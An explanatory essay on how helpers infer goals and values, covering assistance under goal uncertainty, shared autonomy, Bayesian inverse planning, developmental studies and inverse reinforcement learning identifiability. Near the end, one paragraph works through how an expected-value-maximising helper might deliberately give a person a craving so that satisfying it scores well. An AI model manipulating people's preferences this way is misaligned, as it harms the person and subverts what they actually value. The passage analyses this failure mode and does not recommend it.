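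To find such a method, Fern and colleagues restricted the model so that each of the helpee's actions has a matching helper action, such as opening a door just before she would have opened it. She gets a bonus of 1 if she takes up the offer, and if it doesn't suit her goal, she ignores it and carries on without penalty. This requires a helpee who can manage reasonably well alone and always takes up help that suits her. Unwanted offers must also do no harm, so the model covers opening a wrong door but not carrying a box to the wrong room.

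Finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete if chance affects what happens, but a simple policy does nearly as well. The helper keeps a list of the goals consistent with everything the helpee has done. At each turn, it offers the help that suits the largest share of those goals, weighted by their starting probabilities, without planning beyond that offer.

A helper who knew the goal would have every offer accepted, so the number of refused offers measures what ignorance costs. The main theorem is that this number, on average, is no greater than the entropy of the goal distribution. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

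H = −Σ p(g) log₂ p(g)

Here p(g) is the starting probability of goal g, and the sum runs over all the goals. With eight equally likely goals, each p(g) is 1/8 and its logarithm is −3, so the entropy is 3 bits and the helper can expect at most three refusals, however long the task lasts. The entropy is lower when one goal is much more likely than the rest. For the two destinations of the box, it is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.47 bits at p = 0.9.

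The proof depends on each refusal removing at least half of the probability left on the list. Suppose the helper offers action a and the helpee does b instead. Only goals that b suits and a does not stay on the list. If a suited at least half of the remaining probability, those goals have at most the other half. If a suited less than half, so did b, because the helper chose the action that suited the most. After n refusals, the goals on the list therefore have a combined starting probability of at most 1/2ⁿ. The helpee's real goal g is still among them, so its starting probability p(g) is also at most 1/2ⁿ, and n is at most log₂(1/p(g)). Averaging this limit over all the goals gives the entropy.

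Now suppose the box could be for any of eight rooms, and the way to them forks three times, with a door on each branch. At each fork the neighbour opens one of the two doors, and if it is the wrong one, the woman opens the other herself. He is wrong half the time, so he makes 1.5 mistakes on average. Fern and colleagues use a tree of this shape to show that in some problems no helper can average fewer mistakes than half the base-2 logarithm of the number of goals. They leave open whether the gap between 1.5 and 3 can be closed.

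Doubling the number of goals adds only one possible refusal to the bound, but the bound depends on several assumptions. The helpee's real goal has to be on the list and stay there. If the woman absent-mindedly takes a wrong turn, the neighbour will cross off the room she actually wants. Wrong starting probabilities matter less. They raise the bound by an amount that depends on how far they are from the truth, but a helper who treats all eight goals as equally likely will never get more than three refusals. The most important assumption is that wrong offers are harmless. If each one took six minutes of the woman's time, the neighbour could waste 18 minutes without exceeding the limit of three refusals.

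### Trying it with people

For problems outside the restricted version, Fern and colleagues went back to expected costs. For each possible goal, the helper estimates the total cost of taking an action now and then finishing the task. It averages these costs, weighting each by the current probability of that goal. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) uses the same kind of average in a later assistant.

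Twelve computer science graduate students tested the method in two games. In the first, the player crossed a grid of 49 squares to fetch something such as wood or gold, and had to open a door to leave each square. The helper could open one door before each move. In the second, the player cooked one of eight dishes, and the helper could fetch, mix and heat ingredients. The researchers did not let the helper pour ingredients, because pouring can't be undone.

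They compared two ways of estimating the cost of finishing the task. In the first, the helper assumed that it would help once and the player would do the rest. In the second, it assumed that it would keep helping and would know the goal from the next turn on.

| Game | Actions saved, supposing one act of help | Actions saved, supposing full help later |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | 55% | 51% |
| Kitchen | 64% | 54% |

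The researchers measured savings against the calculated minimum number of actions a player would need alone, so the figures may understate the benefit to ordinary players. In the door game, opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and a helper who knew the goal would have saved 78%. The kitchen helper did worse on the second estimate because it tended to wait until one dish looked much more likely than the others. This is probably because a helper who expects to know the goal on the next turn also expects to lose little by waiting.

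Players said they liked that the helper tolerated roundabout routes, and it cut their work by about half even when they took one. But the researchers had set the goals, so the list of possible goals was complete, and each action counted the same for every player. These studies show that the method can handle an unknown destination, but they don't test whether it can handle people who find different things tiresome.

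A third test used records of 810 requests to open or save a file on a computer with 226 folders. A simulated user needed an average of 2.6 clicks with the standard Windows prediction, 1.37 with an existing program that recommended folders, and 1.23 with the new helper. The new helper revised its suggestions after each click and considered folders the user had never opened. The simulated user accepted every suggestion that shortened the route to the folder, but a real user might not.

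### Helping before the goal is clear

Waiting for certainty is common in robotics too. In shared autonomy, a person and a computer steer the same machine, such as a robot arm that someone with a disability controls with a joystick. Many such systems predict which object the person wants, then help them reach it. They give little or no help until the prediction is certain enough, because committing too early may make things worse. *AvE* (2020) illustrates this with a robot that mistakes one goal for another, and proposes a kind of help that ignores goals.

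Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, take the average over all the candidate goals instead. For each object on the table, the system works out the cost-to-go, which is the cost still to pay before the arm reaches that object. It then chooses the movement with the lowest expected total:

expected cost of movement a = Σ p(g) × (cost-to-go for goal g after movement a)

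If the hand is between two cups, moving towards one takes it away from the other, so the system does little until the person's steering favours one of them. If both cups are further ahead, moving forward helps with either, so the system can start at once. The shared door in the box example plays the same role as moving forward. A neighbour who waited until he was 80% sure of the room would do nothing at p = 0.5, and the woman would lose two minutes he could have saved her.

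An exact answer is again infeasible to compute, so Javdani and colleagues approximate it with a method called hindsight optimization. The system calculates as if it will learn the person's goal at the next moment. This makes the rest of the task look easier than it is, and the system never acts just to find out more about the goal. They argue that this does little harm when a person is steering all the time, because the steering provides evidence anyway. It also keeps the robot from moving the arm somewhere unhelpful just to see how the person reacts.

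In their first study, ten people with experience in robotics used a robot arm to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once with the new system and once with a system that predicted a single goal. They were faster with the new system and moved the joystick less, but they felt less in control. One of them recognised that the new system was faster but said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". When asked which system they preferred, on a scale from 1 (the single-goal system) to 7 (the new one), they gave an average of 2.9. With ten people, the difference from the neutral score of 4 was not statistically significant.

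*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) describes a harder task, in which 22 people had to line up a fork above one of three bites of food. The joystick could control only two kinds of movement at a time, so people had to press a button to switch modes before turning the fork to point down. This was the most tedious part, and it came first. The older system took 29.4 seconds on average to become confident enough to help, and by then people had usually turned the fork themselves. The new system could help before it had identified which bite a person wanted, because the fork had to point down for all three. With it, people finished the whole task in 18.5 seconds on average, and eight of the 22 never had to switch modes.

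This time people liked the new system better than the older one and ranked it higher, although they again felt less in control. They also tried a fully automatic version, which was the fastest but chose the bite for them. One person complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". On average, people ranked the automatic version below steering the arm with no help, though the difference was not significant.

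In another experiment in the same paper, a person tied ribbons around four boxes while the robot stamped them, and the two could not work on the same box at once. To stay out of the way, the robot only had to know one box the person would not choose next. A robot that picked a box once it was 50% confident and then stuck to its choice had its hand within 8 cm of the person's 0.44% of the time. A robot that kept averaging over the possibilities never came that close, but it moved more slowly, and the job took 65.9 seconds instead of 60.6. People gave lower ratings when they had seen a collision, and once the researchers allowed for that, the method made no difference to the ratings.

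### The cost the model left out

People gave up some control in both the grasping and the feeding task, but they clearly preferred the new system only when it spared them a tedious part of the work. A natural reading is that people dislike losing control in itself, but some will accept it if it saves them enough effort. The system's calculations had no good measure of either the loss of control or the effort saved. They were based on distance to the target, so turning the fork counted for no more than moving it. The 2015 version did include a penalty for departing from the joystick command, but the penalty was the same for every user, and Javdani and colleagues later showed that in practice it just added the robot's movement to the person's.

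The strongest evidence comes from one participant in the grasping study who preferred the older system. This person often pushed the joystick against the direction of the help. The researchers worked out what help the system would have given if it had known the right object from the start, and the person's movements sometimes went against that help too. Better prediction of the goal would not have solved this problem, because the system was wrong about how the person wanted to reach the object.

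Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, measured the loss more directly. They had 24 participants pick up objects with a robot arm whose direction was a weighted mix of the participant's command and the robot's. In one part of the study, they changed the weights without telling the participants. When the robot's share was larger, participants performed better but had a weaker sense that they were the ones acting on the world. This need not happen with every kind of automation, since Collier and colleagues also cite experiments in which more automation strengthened that sense.

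They also describe an earlier trial, by Kim and colleagues (2012), in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm for three weeks. Full automation took much less effort, but those who steered the arm themselves were more satisfied on average. The two methods took about the same time, so they gave up little speed for the extra control.

One response is to step in less often. McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, built a copilot that overrides a person's action only when its own would be better for every possible goal. People landing a simulated spacecraft preferred this copilot to flying alone and to a copilot that was always active, and they reported more autonomy than with the always-active one. A neighbour who followed this rule would open the door but would not carry the box until he was certain which room it should go to. At p = 0.9, that gives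 up 2.8 minutes on average, which is a waste if the woman would happily hand over the box, but perhaps not if she wants to carry it.

Suppose having someone take the box out of her hands is as bad for her as losing c minutes, but she doesn't mind someone opening a door. Carrying the box to the attic is now worth 12p − 6 − c, which is better than opening the door only when p is above (8 + c)/12. If c is 1, the threshold rises from 2/3 to 3/4. If c is more than 4, the neighbour should open the door even when he is certain where the box is going, so knowing the destination no longer helps him choose.

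Usually he won't know c either. Suppose p is 0.9 and c is equally likely to be 0 or 6. Carrying the box to the attic then saves her 4.8 − 3 = 1.8 minutes on average, so he should open the door, which saves her 2. If he learned the destination, he would carry the box there, for an average of 6 − 3 = 3 minutes, 1 more than opening the door. If he learned instead whether she minds, he would carry the box to the attic when she doesn't, saving 4.8, and open the door when she does, saving 2. That averages 3.4 minutes, 1.4 more than always opening the door, so learning whether she minds is worth more than learning the destination.

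## Inferring what someone wants from what they do

So far the neighbour has been given his probabilities. In practice he has to infer them, and if nobody speaks, his main evidence is what the woman does. A step towards the attic stairs suggests that the box is for the attic, but he still has to decide how strongly. He can do this with inverse planning, which the model of the star game used to infer blue's intention, by finding the goals that would make her actions sensible.

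### From actions to goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, set out a version that many later models of helping build on. An observer who follows it does four things:

1. List the goals the person might have, and give each a starting probability.
2. For each goal, work out how good each available action would be. On a journey, the best action is the one with the lowest total of its own cost and the cost-to-go from where it leads.
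3. Turn these values into probabilities by assuming that the person is more likely to choose a better action, but does not always choose the best one.
4. When the person acts, use Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the goals that made the action likely and lower the others.

The third step uses a formula called the softmax:

P(a | g) = exp(β × U(a, g)) / Σ exp(β × U(a′, g))

Here U(a, g) is how good action a is for goal g, and the sum runs over every action a′ the person could have taken. The number β is the rationality parameter. If β is 0, the person chooses at random, and if it is very large, the person almost always takes the best action.

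Suppose the woman has come through the shared door, with the attic stairs on her left and the kitchen on her right. A step to the left puts her one step closer to the attic and one step farther from the kitchen, so it is worth 1 if she is going to the attic and −1 if she is going to the kitchen. A step to the right is worth the reverse. If β is 1, she steps left with probability e/(e + 1/e), or 0.88, if she is going to the attic, and with probability 0.12 if she is going to the kitchen. The neighbour thought the two rooms equally likely, so after seeing one step to the left he should give the attic a probability of 0.88. If he thinks she moves less reliably, he should infer less from the same step.

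| Steps seen towards the attic | Probability of the attic, β = 0.2 | Probability of the attic, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 0.88 | over 0.999 |

Each step multiplies the odds in favor of the attic by e to the power 2β, which is about 7.4 when β is 1 and 1.5 when it is 0.2. Five steps from an erratic walker (β = 0.2) are therefore as informative as one from a purposeful walker (β = 1).

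This can change what the neighbour should do. Suppose carrying the box still either saves 6 minutes or wastes 6, and she dislikes handing it over as much as losing 2 minutes. Now that the door is open, carrying the box to the attic is worth 12p − 8 minutes, so he should offer only when p is above 2/3. He should offer after her first step if β is 1, but wait until her second if β is 0.2.

The softmax also allows for mistakes. In the method Fern and colleagues used for their bound on refusals, the helper rules out any goal that does not fit an action, so one wrong turn can eliminate the true goal. With the softmax, a wrong turn only makes the true goal less likely. If the woman steps left and then right, the neighbour is back at 0.5.

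### Guessing where an alien is going

To test whether people reason like this, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving across a grid. They told them the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three places, marked A, B and C. Each animation stopped before the alien arrived, and people rated how likely each place was to be its goal.

In some scenes, a solid wall stood in the alien's way. When the alien walked around it, people rated A and B about equally likely to be its goal, since the way around was the shortest route to both. In other scenes, the wall had a gap. When the alien walked around that wall, people rated B lower, because an alien going to B could have taken a shortcut through the gap. The alien moved the same way in both cases, so people must have considered what it could have done instead.

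In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and then judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. Baker and colleagues compared the ratings from both experiments with four models. The numbers are average correlations.

| What the model assumes about the goal | Judged along the way | Judged afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| It can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
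| It stays the same, with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| It is probably whatever the last move pointed to | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The last model is a rule of thumb that uses only the last move. It did nearly as well as the best model because the last move and the whole path usually suggest the same goal. It matched people's judgments less well when an alien had walked around a wall with a gap and its latest moves fitted A and B equally well. The rule of thumb rated the two goals about equally likely, but people thought A was nearly twice as likely because they remembered the gap.

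In the first experiment, the model with a fixed goal fitted people's ratings best with β at 0.5, while the model with changing goals fitted them best with β at 2. If the goal is fixed, a detour can only be carelessness, so the fixed-goal model fitted best with a lower β, which represents a more careless alien. A helper who keeps finding someone irrational may likewise have failed to consider that person's real goal. If the woman turns around halfway to the stairs, for example, the neighbour may think her absent-minded when she has only gone back to shut a window.

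In the second experiment, the model with changing goals also did best with β at 0.5. Baker and colleagues suggest this may be because judging an earlier moment was harder and because their instructions had mentioned that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go. If the instructions did affect the result, then what people hear about someone changes how much they read into that person's actions.

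These results show how people judge, not how often they are right. The aliens had no minds, so there was nothing to check people's judgments against. A high correlation means only that the model and the average person gave similar answers.

### Separating the cost from the reward

Knowing that the woman is going to the attic doesn't tell the neighbour how much she wants the box there or how heavy it feels to her. The naïve utility calculus, which supplied the terms "cost" and "reward" earlier, extends inverse planning to questions like these. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues propose that observers consider many possible combinations of costs and rewards, and ask which of them would have led the agent to act as it did:

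P(costs, rewards | actions) ∝ P(actions | costs, rewards) × P(costs, rewards)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is what the observer believed before seeing anything. To allow for mistakes, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues use the softmax again, but they divide utility by a noise parameter instead of multiplying it by β.

If we ignore mistakes, a burden that someone accepts for a reward sets a minimum on how much they value the reward, and a burden they refuse sets a maximum. If a woman carries a box of old letters up three flights of stairs, the letters must be worth at least that effort to her. If she carries it across a room, they might be worth a great deal or almost nothing. Someone who won't cross a room for the letters cares little about them, but someone who won't climb three flights may still care quite a lot.

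Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, tested this logic with 80 infants. In one cartoon, a character jumped a low barrier to reach a first figure but refused a medium one. To reach a second figure, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. It reached both figures equally often, so infants could tell that it valued the second more only from the barriers it was willing to jump. The character then went to one of the two figures, which now stood on level ground at the same distance from it. The infants looked for 27.0 seconds on average when it chose the first figure and 21.6 seconds when it chose the second, as if the first choice surprised them.

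Two of the three experiments used ramps or gaps instead of barriers, with similar results. A rule such as "it prefers whatever it climbs higher for" cannot explain the result with gaps. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues found no sign that 12-month-olds expect a helper to save someone else effort. Infants may therefore be able to infer from someone's actions how much effort a goal takes and how much that person values it before they expect anyone to help on that basis. However, the two studies used different cartoons.

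Older children can say what they have inferred. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2014), in *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)*, showed five- and six-year-olds a puppet, Ernie, who found a short box easy to climb and a tall one tiring. When a banana and a watermelon slice were both on the short box, Ernie took the banana. When the banana was moved to the tall box, he took the watermelon. He had chosen each fruit once, but 12 of 16 children said that he liked the banana more. His choices show that he did, but not by enough to make up for the extra climb. In a control version, with all the fruit on the table beside the boxes, 7 of 16 children chose the corresponding fruit, about as many as would be expected from guessing.

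In the next experiment, only one of two puppets could climb a tall box, and children had to infer which one could not. Cookie Monster preferred cookies to crackers, and Grover liked them equally. With a cookie on the tall box and a cracker on a short one, both puppets took the cracker. Grover had reason to do so even if he could climb, because the cracker took less effort to reach. Cookie Monster was giving up a treat he liked better, so he was probably the one who could not climb. Twelve of 16 children chose him. In another version, with clovers and daisies, Grover had the strong preference, and 13 of 16 children chose Grover.

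The children could also set up a situation that would reveal how hard an action was for someone. In a third experiment, they had to find out whether a puppet could climb by placing a cookie and a cracker, or a clover and a daisy, on the two boxes. Fourteen of 16 put the puppet's favourite on the tall box. A helper who wants to know how much something matters to a person could likewise notice what the person does when getting it takes effort.

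People make similar inferences about how much someone cares about others. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which two-year-olds saw one puppet make a toy play music on the first try and another succeed only after several. Both puppets then refused to help a parent with the toy. The children preferred to play with the skilled puppet but thought the clumsy one was nicer. A refusal shows that the weight w is below the helper's effort divided by the helpee's gain. If the gain is 6 and helping takes an effort of 1 for the skilled puppet and 3 for the clumsy one, the skilled puppet's w must be below 1/6, but the clumsy one's could be anything below 1/2.

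All of these inferences start by assuming that actions are undesirable in themselves and outcomes are rewarding. But Jara-Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that other combinations can often fit the same behaviour.

### Telling help from hindrance

*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) introduced the first model to apply inverse planning to helping. Two figures, Small and Large, move around a maze that contains a flower and a tree. Small wants to reach one of these. Large may also want to reach one, or may want to help or hinder Small. If Large wants to help or hinder, its reward has the same form as the earlier formula for the helper's utility, with a positive weight for helping and a negative one for hindering. The model infers both figures' goals together, because an observer cannot recognise Large's help without some idea of what Small is trying to do.

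Twenty adults watched 24 scenes and guessed Large's goal at four points in each. Ullman and colleagues compared the adults' answers with those of the inverse planning model and of an alternative based on ten visual cues, such as the distance between the figures. Overall, the two did about equally well, with correlations of 0.83 for inverse planning and 0.77 for the cues. The cues were enough to show when Large was going to the flower. But on whether Large was helping or hindering, the correlation was 0.73 for inverse planning and only 0.44 for the cues.

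The cues did badly here because Large could help by pushing Small towards the flower, moving a boulder out of the way or stepping aside. When Ullman and colleagues fitted the cue model to scenes where no boulder moved and then tested it on scenes where one did, the correlation was 0.42.

In one scenario, Small was close to the flower when Large came up from below, pushed it one step nearer and went off to the tree. People took this as strong evidence that Large was helping. Under the inverse-planning model it was not strong evidence, because Small would soon have reached the flower anyway and Large could have avoided the effort. Ullman and colleagues also note that people often help with goals they think will probably fail, which the model cannot explain. Both cases suggest that people do not reserve their help for when it will make the most difference, so an observer who assumes that they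 do will fail to recognize some helping.

### Helpers who hold back

People only watched in these experiments, whereas Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *Help me help you*, had participants act on their guesses. Eighty pairs of people played an online game with ten red, blue and green blocks in three rooms, each divided in two. One player, the helpee, had one of 48 possible secret goals, such as moving all the blue blocks to room C, clearing a room or uncovering every block of one colour. The players took turns, and the helper could move a block or pass. Each pair played ten games in the same roles.

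Kumar and Steyvers scored every move by how it changed the smallest number of moves needed to finish. A useful move lowered that number and scored 1, a harmful move raised it and scored −1, and a move that left it unchanged scored 0.

Most of the helpees' moves were useful, and their useful first moves tended to rule out more goals than randomly chosen useful moves would have. In one example, the goal is to get the blue blocks into room C. The helpee can move a blue block there at once, or first move a green block covering a blue one. Both moves bring the goal one step closer, but moving the blue block is consistent with only 6 of the 48 possible goals, while moving the green block is consistent with 12. If all the goals are equally likely at the start, the helper gets 3 bits of information from the blue move and 2 from the green.

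Kumar and Steyvers conclude that helpees were thinking about what the helper would infer. In their model, such a helpee favours moves that make the true goal easier to guess. This matters because, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains, what the helper can infer from an action depends on how the person would have acted with other goals. But people might also move a blue block first because it is the most direct move. To rule this out, the experiment would have needed helpees who played the same games alone.

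The helpers were more hesitant. They passed on over 40% of their first turns and on nearly a quarter of all turns, although the instructions encouraged the players to share the work. As the game went on, they passed less and made more useful moves.

A simple inverse-planning model does not predict this. In Kumar and Steyvers's baseline model, the helper works out the probability of each goal, averages the score of each possible move over the goals, and favours moves with a high average. Passing scores 0, so the helper rarely passes if any move has a clearly positive average. Their "careful helper" also considers the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest goals:

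P(pass) ∝ ln[(1 − α × gap) / (α × gap)]

α sets how quickly the helper becomes willing to act as the gap grows. With α at 1, the right-hand side is 2.9 for a gap of 0.05 and 0.8 for a gap of 0.3. It reaches 0 at a gap of 0.5 and is negative beyond that, so it is more a measure of reluctance than a probability.

In the example, after the helpee has moved the blue block to room C, the helper could move another blue block there. The baseline helper makes this move with probability 0.045, which is low because there are dozens of moves to choose from, and passes with probability 0.001. The careful helper makes the move with probability 0.001 and passes with probability 0.976. When Kumar and Steyvers fitted both models to each player's first moves, the careful helper came closer to what people did.

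But it is odd to wait until one goal is more likely than the others, because at least three of the six remaining goals involve getting the second blue block out of room A or into room C, and moving it would help with any of those. A helper who passes because these goals are equally likely is like a neighbour who won't open the shared door until he knows which room the woman is going to.

### What waiting gains and costs

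Passing protected the helpers from making a harmful move. It gave them no extra information, since they would have seen the helpee's next move anyway. In the two-goal example with β at 1, the helper is 88% sure after one move, so a move towards the more likely goal scores 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76 on average, which the helper gives up by passing. With β at 0.2, the helper is 60% sure and gives up only 0.2.

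These figures assume that a wrong move does as much harm as a right one does good. Suppose a wrong move instead sets the helpee back three moves, because she has to notice it, undo it and work out what the helper was thinking. With a 60% chance of being right, acting now scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the helper should pass. Acting is worthwhile only when that chance is above 75%. With β at 1, the helper should still act after the first move, but with β at 0.2, the helper should wait for the third.

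A helper who passes may think that mistakes are serious, or that the helpee's moves are unreliable evidence. Kumar and Steyvers suggest a third possibility, that the helpers did not know what kinds of goal to expect. They modelled only first moves, which are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

Designers of AI assistants face the same trade-off. *MindZero* (2026) describes a test in which a helper watches someone who wants to put together two blocks of particular colours. The helper is scored on how much it speeds up the task. A helper that works out the goal late has little left to help with, and one that commits early to a wrong guess can lose a lot of time before correcting it. The helper also has to generate the possible goals itself, whereas Kumar and Steyvers's models start with all 48.

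The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) follows a stricter rule. It looks for signs of an unstated goal, such as a person searching for something or failing repeatedly at the same action, and for false beliefs, such as a mistaken idea of where an object is. It steps in only when one of these is keeping the person from finishing the task, so it may notice a false belief and stay silent. This spares people unnecessary interruptions, but it also rules out help that would only make a task easier, such as a neighbour opening the door for the woman when she could do it herself.

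## Why actions alone leave values uncertain

A person who is failing at a task visibly needs help. It is harder to tell whether someone who manages well would like things to be easier. Suppose a woman walks 30 minutes to the village every morning by a path round a hill. A direct path takes 10, but brambles hang over part of it. Her neighbour could spend a Saturday cutting them back, if that would help her.

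A walker who goes round the brambles on the direct path may do so for the view or out of habit. She may not realize that she could push through them. Or she may mind walking so little that she would rather walk another 20 minutes than get a few scratches.

Let c be the cost to her of a minute's walking, v what the view is worth to her, and b how bad the brambles seem to her. Going round costs her 30c − v and the direct path costs her 10c + b, so if she compares them she will go round when

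20c < v + b

If the neighbour clears the path, b falls to 0. She then saves 20c − v by taking the direct path, or nothing if 20c − v is negative, because she will keep going round.

| Why she goes round | c | v | b | What clearing the path saves her per walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes the view | 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| She thinks the direct path is blocked | 0.1 | 0 | 5 | 2, once she finds out |
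| She hardly minds walking | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Habit | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 2 if she tries the direct path, otherwise 0 |

A woman who thinks the path is blocked would save 1 per walk if the neighbour told her she could get through. A woman acting from habit could save 1 today by pushing through the brambles, but she never compares the paths.

If she does compare them, her choice shows that 20c − v is less than b. That sets a maximum on what clearing the path could save her, but no minimum. Watching for more mornings won't help, because any of the four reasons would lead her to go round every day. Values are identifiable from a given kind of evidence if enough of it would single them out, so hers are not identifiable from her morning walks.

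### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Computer scientists call this problem inverse reinforcement learning. They try to recover the reward function behind an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. A reward function usually gives each step a single number, its benefits minus its drawbacks. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first formal account of the problem and described the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is best.

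That set always includes the function that gives 0 to everything. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, every policy is optimal under this function, so it fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell avoided such answers by looking for the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the zero function, but it can also exaggerate how strong a preference is. If a walker takes the long way round, the method would favour the explanation that he loves the view and hates brambles over the explanation that he slightly prefers the long way, though both fit what he did.

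There are also changes to a reward function that never alter the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified one large family of them. Give each place a number Φ, its potential, and change the reward for every step like this:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(place reached) − Φ(place left)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that sets how much the agent cares about what comes one step later. Suppose γ is 1, the hilltop has a potential of 5 and everywhere else has 0. A woman whose walk takes her over the hilltop gains 5 when she reaches it and loses 5 when she leaves, so her total is the same as before. We can't tell from her walks whether she is indifferent to the hilltop or delighted to arrive and equally sorry to go. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that no other kind of addition to the reward is guaranteed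 to leave the best behaviour unchanged in every environment.

This does a helper little harm, because every complete route keeps its place in the ranking. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly which reward functions rank all policies in the same order. A more troublesome case they found is moving reward between an action's possible results while keeping the action's average reward the same. Like adding potentials or multiplying every reward by a positive number, this leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

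For example, suppose the direct path leaves the woman's shoes muddy on half of all days. She may mind the mud, which makes a walk worse for her by 2 units when it happens. Or she may dislike the path itself, which makes every walk on it worse by 1 unit. The average is 1 in both cases, so she will make the same choices. But draining the path makes her walks better by 1 unit on average if she minds the mud, and no better if she dislikes the path. Someone who only wants to predict her walks while the path stays as it is can ignore this difference, but it matters to a helper, because helping often means changing what follows from a person's actions.

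Watching the woman during a dry week would settle the question, since she would find the path more attractive if she minds only the mud. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that observers can resolve this kind of ambiguity by watching an agent with the same rewards act in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors. Their result covers agents that choose somewhat at random, in a way much like the softmax.

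The neighbour could apply the same approach to the woman's four possible reasons. The next table uses the earlier numbers to show which path she would take on three unusual days.

| Why she usually goes round | Fog hides the view | Someone tells her she can get through the brambles | A heavy load makes each minute ten times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes the view | Direct | Round | Direct |
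| She thinks the direct path is blocked | Round | Direct | Direct |
| She hardly minds walking | Round | Round | Direct |
| Habit | Round | Round | Round |

Each reason gives a different pattern, so three days would be enough to tell them apart if these were the only possible reasons. But a woman who takes the direct path in fog might be afraid of getting lost on the hill.

### Separating values from mistakes

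Real people do not always take the same path, and how often they vary is also evidence. Suppose the woman goes round on 88% of mornings. In the softmax, β times the difference in utility between the two paths is then about 2. She may prefer going round by 2 and choose fairly reliably (β = 1), or prefer it by 10 and choose carelessly (β = 0.2). It is even mathematically possible that she prefers the direct path by 2 and tends to pick whichever path is worse for her (β = −1). Her choices depend only on the product, so observing more mornings will not determine either factor separately.

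Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the difficulty does not depend on the softmax. Their argument has seven steps:

1. What a person does depends on a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever turns rewards into actions, including all of the person's biases and mistakes.
2. The most an observer can learn by watching is the person's policy for every situation. The observer has to infer the reward function and the planner from that.
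3. Every reward function fits the policy if it has the right planner. For instance, a planner might ignore the rewards and produce the observed actions regardless.
4. The observer therefore needs some other reason to prefer one pair of reward function and planner. A natural one is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair.
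5. Some absurd pairs are about as simple as possible. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy, and the absurd pairs contain hardly anything else.
6. A pair that people would find reasonable is more complex, because it also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad each one is.
7. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the absurd pairs.

Three absurd pairs of wants and ways of choosing fit the walker's actions. She may want nothing at all and go round anyway. She may want only to do what she does, and always take the action with the highest immediate reward. Or she may want to do anything except what she does, and always take the action with the lowest immediate reward.

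Armstrong and Mindermann proved that these pairs are among the simplest in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They only conjectured that reasonable pairs are more complex, mainly because human error is so detailed. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, and sometimes change their minds, about which choices are rational.

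But Occam's razor fails even without the conjecture. If we reverse both the reward function and the planner, the new pair fits the behaviour equally well and is about equally simple. For example, a woman who wants to reach the village and plans well acts the same way as one who wants to stay away and plans as badly as possible. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, compares such pairs to scientific theories that make identical predictions. Either theory is good enough for making predictions, but the neighbour needs to know which woman is on the path, because clearing it would help one and harm the other.

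In a less extreme example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think her cards will win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think he has the better hand because he seems confident. Seeing how she plays when she knows his cards would normally show which she wants. But this works only if the observer already assumes she is trying to get what she wants, so watching her in more varied situations cannot replace that assumption.

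The ambiguity becomes more serious if the helper can change how a person acts. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from their purchases that they really like the products. A helper that maximizes expected value might manipulate someone deliberately. Suppose leaving a person alone is worth 10 by her ordinary values, and giving her a craving that the helper can easily satisfy lowers this to 9. The helper thinks there is a 1% chance that satisfying the craving is what she really values, in which case giving her the craving is worth 200. The expected value of doing so is 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 200 = 10.91, which is more than 10, so the helper gives her the craving.

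### Assumptions about people

People regularly judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others want and how they go wrong. The assumption that people choose what is good for them more often than what is bad is enough to rule out the explanation that the woman plans as badly as possible. A human helper can also assume that most people mind scratches, enjoy views and form habits.

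Such assumptions exclude the absurd explanations, but their details must also be correct. Researchers have tried to improve them by modelling human tendencies such as dislike of risk and a preference for sooner rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will be free of error, except perhaps in very narrow domains. So it matters whether a mostly accurate model leads to mostly accurate conclusions about a person's values.

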